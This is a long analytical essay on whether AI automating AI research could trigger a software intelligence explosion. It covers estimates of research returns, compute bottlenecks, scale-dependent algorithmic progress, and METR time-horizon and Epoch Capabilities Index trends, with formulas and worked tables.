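The tasks that AI cannot do limit how much efficiency gains alone can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work and AI can do 90 of them. People still have to do the other ten, so the project speeds up at most tenfold, however cheap and fast AI becomes.

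Gains in capability alone can't sustain acceleration either, because they don't increase the total amount of AI labour. Suppose AI can do more tasks every year, but the chips never supply more work than 1,000 human researchers could do. New abilities then spread the same labour over more tasks. Even when AI can do every task, the laboratory has only its own staff plus the equivalent of 1,000 more researchers. Progress slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it would with a fixed number of human researchers.

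An explosion therefore requires two returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

In these formulas, A stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At σ = 0, research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, as in the 100-hour project. A higher σ makes the human-only tasks less of an obstacle, so the capability condition is easier to meet.

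In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines the pace of progress. If efficiency returns were 3 and capability returns 0.8, progress would eventually fade. The model also allows an explosion without full automation, as long as the human-only share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough. In the 100-hour project, cutting human work from ten hours to five doubles the maximum speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold, and cutting it to two and a half doubles it again.

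Tadepalli drew values for the model's inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. A more robust finding is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so making AI labour cheaper is the more likely bottleneck. But the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new systems, either of which could be the tighter limit.

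### Two forecasts from 2025

In its 2025 report, Forethought estimated that r was between 1 and 4 at the time, but would be between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stopped growing. It concluded that a software-driven explosion was "at least decently likely" if AI fully automated AI research and people did not prevent it. Software might then double every few days. But the lower range extends well below 1, so progress might instead fade.

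Even if progress slows over time, it could still be fast, because AI would start with a far larger workforce than any human laboratory has. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's current chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, if AI of that quality cost no more to run than today's systems. Forethought considers a case where this extra labour initially cuts the doubling time to one month. With r at 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

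Davidson and Houlden went on to ask how large an explosion would be. Their simulations begin when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. They drew the main inputs at random from wide ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
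| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The last row represents a ceiling on how good software can get with a fixed amount of compute. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The results give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how researchers build AI.

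At the median values, the initial speed-up matters more than the feedback loop. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and r drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. But if software progress stayed eight times as fast for a year, it would advance by eight years' worth. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so they would count this as four years of AI progress, which passes the three-year threshold without any further acceleration. Ten years of AI progress in one year is less likely because it usually requires both a high r and a distant ceiling.

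Assuming constant compute makes these forecasts cautious, since developers would probably keep adding chips. Starting the simulation at full automation makes them less cautious, because less advanced AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements. When Davidson and Houlden let AI's contribution build up over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. That version also begins with a higher r and more room for improvement, which probably explains the increase.

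The ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by listing ways AI could learn more efficiently than the human brain and guessing the size of each gain. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

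## How well are the parameters of these models known?

If AI does all AI research and the stock of chips is fixed, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Some published estimates of r for software are above 1 and others are below, and most of their uncertainty ranges include 1.

### Estimating r from past progress

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use round numbers in which software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute all triple each year, so r = ln(3)/ln(3) = 1. The method works only if software efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate.

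Ho and Whitfill (2025) used Bayesian inference in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, starting from a wide range of plausible parameter values and giving more weight to those that fit the data. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field, and output by the field's average rate of software progress. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models.

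Language models had the highest central estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on counting papers. At OpenAI after late 2022, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They guess that compute makes up two thirds of research costs. Weighting the two inputs accordingly gives, in logarithms,

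r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The best data come from chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves play. Using the number of tests as the measure of effort, they estimate r at 0.83 (standard error 0.15). They also obtained median estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two types of mathematical solver. But each of those estimates uses a single output figure, an average growth rate over several years, so nobody can check whether the equation fits. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives most weight to the chess result. For comparison, it puts r for the whole US economy at 0.25 to 0.32.

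Better statistics can't make up for poor data. Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields no measure of research effort fits past progress significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. Few people believe effort has no effect, so the data are too weak to show how much it matters.

### What counts as research, and what counts as progress?

Research in one field often helps another. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work, but adding every vision paper would include much irrelevant research. Ho and Whitfill think the omissions may make r look too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of r.

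Output is even harder to measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One common method compares models of similar ability released at different times. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year. The review's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

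Most estimates of r assume that software efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold while research effort still triples, r is ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, instead of 1.

That difference can change whether progress is predicted to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with r at 1, it would do so if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the recent gain at about 9% a point, based on a fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported after a 16-point rise, though they think fourfold is probably too high. With r at 2.1 and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough.

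Another problem, which Chan and colleagues point out, is that the existing estimates for AI research measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a model. The theory is about the compute needed to run each AI researcher, because the size of an AI workforce depends on it. Nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns for both kinds of efficiency.

### Would a shortage of experiment compute stop the acceleration?

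If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips for testing their ideas, the effect on progress depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if extra thought can largely replace experiments, for instance by picking out the few worth running. If each idea needs its own large test, they are complements, and adding researchers mostly makes everyone wait longer for chips.

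Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes and those with σ below 1 are complements. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and research labour grows n-fold while compute stays fixed. A standard formula gives the increase in effective research effort:

(½ + ½ · n^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1, where this formula breaks down, the increase is √n.

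| Research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 1,000 times as much | 266× | 32× | 10× | 2× |
| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 32× | 2× |

When σ is below 1, a compute bottleneck sets a ceiling that no amount of labour can break. This can rule out growth to infinity and still allow a very large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the value in the 0.83 column as an example, and finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's worth would take about 12 days.

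Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher, and they did. Compute per researcher rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This puts σ at 2.58, so by this estimate a fixed stock of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

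The result reverses if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run becomes ten times as big. A test at full scale then costs five times as much. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the price of this input rises faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which they would not have done if they could have used more labour instead. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

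Both figures come from 27 yearly observations and some rough assumptions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile, because it drops to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, when compute prices are calculated differently.

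The main question is therefore how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Two observations suggest that labour can substitute for compute. Developers already use small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones, and AI might improve those predictions. Compute per researcher has also risen enormously without a shortage of researchers halting progress, which would be surprising if labour and raw compute were strong complements. This second argument is weaker for full-scale experiments, because their number has grown much less. But Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

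Even in the middle case, σ = 1, the effective value of r is r multiplied by labour's share of research costs, which Ho and Whitfill put at about a third. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold.

### Tasks, data and training time

Like scarce compute, hard-to-automate tasks could slow research, because people would still have to do them. There is little evidence on which tasks these will be. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that AI can still set off an explosion if it takes over tasks in both software and hardware research fast enough. They also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

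One test compared what people and AI agents achieve as spending rises. METR had agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that returns to extra spending on AI labour currently diminish quickly. But which skills agents lack can change fast. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

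Data may be a tighter constraint in some fields than in others. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own successful attempts at problems. AI research offers similar feedback, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In biology, the feedback often comes from laboratory experiments, which are slower and more expensive.

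Data also makes past software progress harder to measure. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of that progress came from better data, not better algorithms. If so, the usual counts of researchers and papers leave out much of what produced it, including billions of dollars spent on training material. Some gains from data also don't help at the frontier. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in software efficiency depends, as Epoch AI notes, on someone having already trained the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't make new ones possible with the same compute. Other data work would help at the frontier, and AI could do much of it, including filtering text and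 designing new training problems.

The last of these constraints is training time. If each model takes three months to train, there can be only four generations a year, however many AI researchers there are. Developers can reduce this delay by shortening training runs or by improving an existing model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach can help.

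The standard idea production function contains no such delay, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much progress additional researchers can make at once. This version is more realistic, but it adds another parameter that nobody has measured.

### How much software progress came from larger computers?

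Growth modellers usually treat software efficiency as a multiplier that applies equally to small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to reproduce an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change of basic design described below, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale.

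They then trained models of different sizes. The most important change was from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the compute that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

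Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two rows depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of discoveries may therefore have come from two, which became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

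The measured rate of progress also depends on the older model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, which is a growth rate of zero. The models are the same in both comparisons, and the 63% growth can continue without any new inventions.

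If some past software gains appeared only because training runs grew, an estimate of r includes progress that came from added compute rather than research. This is a serious problem for a model that holds compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as software progress of about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples each year, those rates give r values of 0.83 and 0.37.

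They illustrate the extreme case with the equation

C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until someone adds compute. A million AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms that nobody had the chips to use.

The evidence for scale dependence relies on extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations, and the 2023 estimate extends the same trend to more than 10²². Better settings for the older networks might also narrow the gap. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out most gains from data and from training after the main run. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

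Researchers may also have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past results can't show how many such methods exist. On balance, scale dependence is a good reason to lower estimates of r for a world with fixed compute, but it doesn't show by how much.

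### Thorstad's objection and the modellers' reply

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its supporters haven't adequately defended. He is criticising the strong hypothesis that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than any human.

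Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the acceleration to fail. Ideas become harder to find. Chip makers, for example, need many times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up the same rate of improvement. Research can't run faster than its slowest essential step, and physical limits eventually apply. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in performance, as in chess. Since an intelligence explosion would be an extraordinary event, Thorstad thinks those who predict one need strong evidence that it would overcome these obstacles.

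Modellers reply that their equations already include the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Chip makers had to hire people, whereas AI systems doing research could multiply as software improved. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would enlarge the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but several years of progress could happen in one year before then. Improvement in chess also looks linear partly because of the rating scale, as Ord's example showed.

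This is a good reply to the claim that diminishing returns make acceleration impossible. It's a weaker reply to Thorstad's demand for evidence, because it depends on r being above 1 when compute is fixed, and nobody has measured r under those conditions. Thorstad's general reasons don't show that r is below 1 either.

### What could AI companies measure?

Much of the missing information is inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could make and publish:

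| Measurement | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast software efficiency is growing |
| Software efficiency at several scales of training | How much progress would continue on fixed compute |
| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers | How fast research effort is growing, and how much each input matters |
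| Share of technical advances that AI produces | How much better AI speeds up research |
| AI's performance on real training problems | Which tasks still need people |

The spending figures would be especially useful. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of the budget roughly equals its elasticity. But outsiders have almost no data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research.

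Budget shares indicate the effects of small changes, though, and an explosion would involve very large ones. A company could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either alone but twice the progress from doubling both, that would suggest labour and compute are strong complements.

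Ho and Whitfill propose similar experiments, along with tests of whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The most informative of those tests would need a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

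## What do measurements of current AI show, and how far can the trends be extended?

Trend extrapolation doesn't require an estimate of r. The two measures forecasters use most, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), both show fast and fairly regular progress. But both are least certain for the newest systems, where a forecast has to start.

### How METR measures a time horizon

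*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. The method uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades 30-fold takes eight hours. Software scores the answers.

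To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and timed more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For 21 tasks, METR had no timings and used its own estimates.

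Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a logistic curve to the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is ½, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and an AI with a two-hour horizon has these chances:

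| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The 99% figure is only what the formula implies. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because doing so would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

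### From seven months to less than four

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, the company's o3 had reached 110 minutes, an increase of nearly 12 doublings. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days, so reliability follows with a delay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates this delay at about two doublings, so AI would need roughly 14 months to go from succeeding at a kind of task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time.

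The estimated pace has since increased, partly because METR changed the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older systems and higher estimates for newer ones made the trend steeper.

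Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next time-horizon update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

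| Period | Task set | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original 170 tasks | 207 days |
| since 2023 | original 170 tasks | 165 days |
| since 2023 | 228 tasks | 131 days |
| since 2024 | original 170 tasks | 109 days |
| since 2024 | 228 tasks | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | with longer tasks | about 110 days |

Estimates for short periods are especially unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR used more models and different tasks and estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024. There is strong evidence that growth has been faster than the original seven-month trend, but the current doubling time could plausibly be anywhere between three and four and a half months.

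### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines results from benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because few systems have results on every benchmark. Benchmarks that challenged GPT-4 are too easy for GPT-6, and the newest ones would have been far too hard for GPT-4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to place overlapping results on one scale.

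The method is a form of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. It assigns each AI system an ability θ and each test a difficulty b. The standard formula, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to individual mathematics questions, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b))),

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

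Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, and an old system scores 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. According to the formula, the harder benchmark is two units more difficult. A new system takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is two units above the old system's. The formula also predicts that the new system would score 88% on the easier benchmark.

Only differences in ability matter, so the numbers on the scale can be chosen freely. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

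In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have reached about 168 by that November, so the record was five or six months ahead.

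A steady rise in the ECI and a time horizon that keeps doubling can describe the same progress. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the time horizon, h, represents ability, and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, t, represents difficulty. If ability rises by equal steps, the horizon therefore multiplies by equal factors. At recent rates, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about four ECI points.

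The main difference is that METR bases its difficulty ratings on human working time, while Epoch AI infers them from how well AI systems do. The ECI can therefore include any benchmark, but its scores have no meaning outside the scale. Another year of growth at 14 points per year would bring the record score to 188. That gain would be 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but nobody knows what score an AI needs to do a month of research.

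### How long until a one-month horizon?

The time horizon is better suited to this question. The earlier example of a month-long project started from a horizon of 16 hours, roughly what METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Reaching a full working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, which is about 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 24 months if each takes seven. The table also includes a variation that requires 80% reliability, assuming that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, or 3.2 hours, and another that starts from the horizon of one 40-hour working week reported in November 2026.

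| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 50% | 3.4 | March 2027 | early 2028 |
| 3.2 hours, March 2026 | 80% | 5.7 | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 50% | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month trend and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability. The horizon has since grown faster than that trend, so even the slow column now gives an earlier date.

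The rows starting in March and November don't quite agree at the faster rate. A 16-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 75 hours after eight months, not 40. But "about a working week" is a rough figure from a different set of tasks, and the systems came out before the report did. The mismatch is better evidence that such forecasts are imprecise than that progress has slowed.

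All these dates refer to self-contained software tasks that a program can score, and the results may not carry over to ordinary work.

### How reliable are the measurements of long tasks?

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains the problem using Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon (the task length at which it fails half the time) was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Researchers need plenty of tasks that a system fails in order to estimate its horizon, and with so few left, the result depends heavily on a handful of tasks.

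This uncertainty about the starting point can change a forecast by more than a year, which is as much as the choice between the fast and slow trends. Reaching 167 hours takes 1.3 doublings from 66 hours and five from 5.3 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is five months or 18 months.

The time humans need is also less certain for long tasks. METR had measured it for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole set have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement.

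Errors in human times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also half as long, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. This would shift the date of a one-month horizon by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

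An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose the estimates are correct for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 32-hour tasks. A rise from one hour to 32 would then look like five doublings but be only four, and an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months would actually be 4.5. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause an error in the opposite direction. Long tasks would look shorter than they are, so true progress would be faster than measured. Only METR has the data to check whether this happened.

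Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor also doesn't always make the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the results of 26 systems, and compared this with how long people take. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises steadily on either side of that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons passed through the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of their growth in those years probably came from only a small gain in ability. The flat stretch can't explain the later rise from one hour to many.

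More tasks and better timing would reduce most of these errors. Cotra raises the separate problem that few tasks are truly a month long. Debugging one program is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller jobs that a team can do in parallel. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, and by the same logic many large projects are collections of shorter tasks.

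If all large projects could be divided into smaller tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some copies acting as managers. Its time horizon would then become unlimited instead of doubling again. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would work.

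### Why several curves fit the same data

Suppose the time horizon was two hours a year ago and is 16 hours today. The three curves below all pass through both points. The exponential doubles every four months. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The S-curve, also called a sigmoid, starts like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling, which is 160 hours in this example.

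| Date | S-curve | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years ago | 14 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 1 year ago | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 6 months ago | 5.8 hours | 5.7 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Today | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In 1 year | 79 hours | 128 hours | 341 hours |
| In 2 years | 143 hours | 1,024 hours | about 123,000 hours |

The past values differ by less than METR's usual margin of error. For one version of GPT-4, for example, METR estimated 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. The forecasts differ about fourfold after one year and more than 800-fold after two. Extending the trend by one year is therefore much safer than extending it by two or three, even when the fit looks excellent.

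The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. A common form is

h = K / (1 + e^(−g(t−t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, g is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which the curve stops getting steeper. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly K·e^(g(t−t₀)), which is an exponential. Doubling K and moving t₀ later by ln(2)/g leaves that expression unchanged. Two S-curves with very different ceilings can therefore agree on every measurement so far.

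Epoch AI tried to choose between curves by fitting them to earlier data and checking how well they predicted later results. It compared eight shapes on four measures. On the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, progress had sped up since 2023. The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, one for systems with reasoning training and one for those without. The reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. (Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth.)

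Progress may have sped up once, when reasoning systems arrived, and then become steady again. But for each measure, several continuously accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well as a single change in speed, and those curves imply that progress will keep speeding up. Of the four measures, only a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration. The other three focus mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

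The shape also depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example.

### The case for a slowdown

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon results for 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so growth on this curve had already begun to slow. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes when horizons are measured in minutes.

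This comparison favours the S-curve partly because it measures errors in minutes. Five minutes is a small error for a system with a three-hour horizon but 150 times GPT-2's entire horizon, so minimising squared errors in minutes lets the newest few systems determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold error the same weight at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimise different quantities and that they tested the S-curve only on the data used to fit it.

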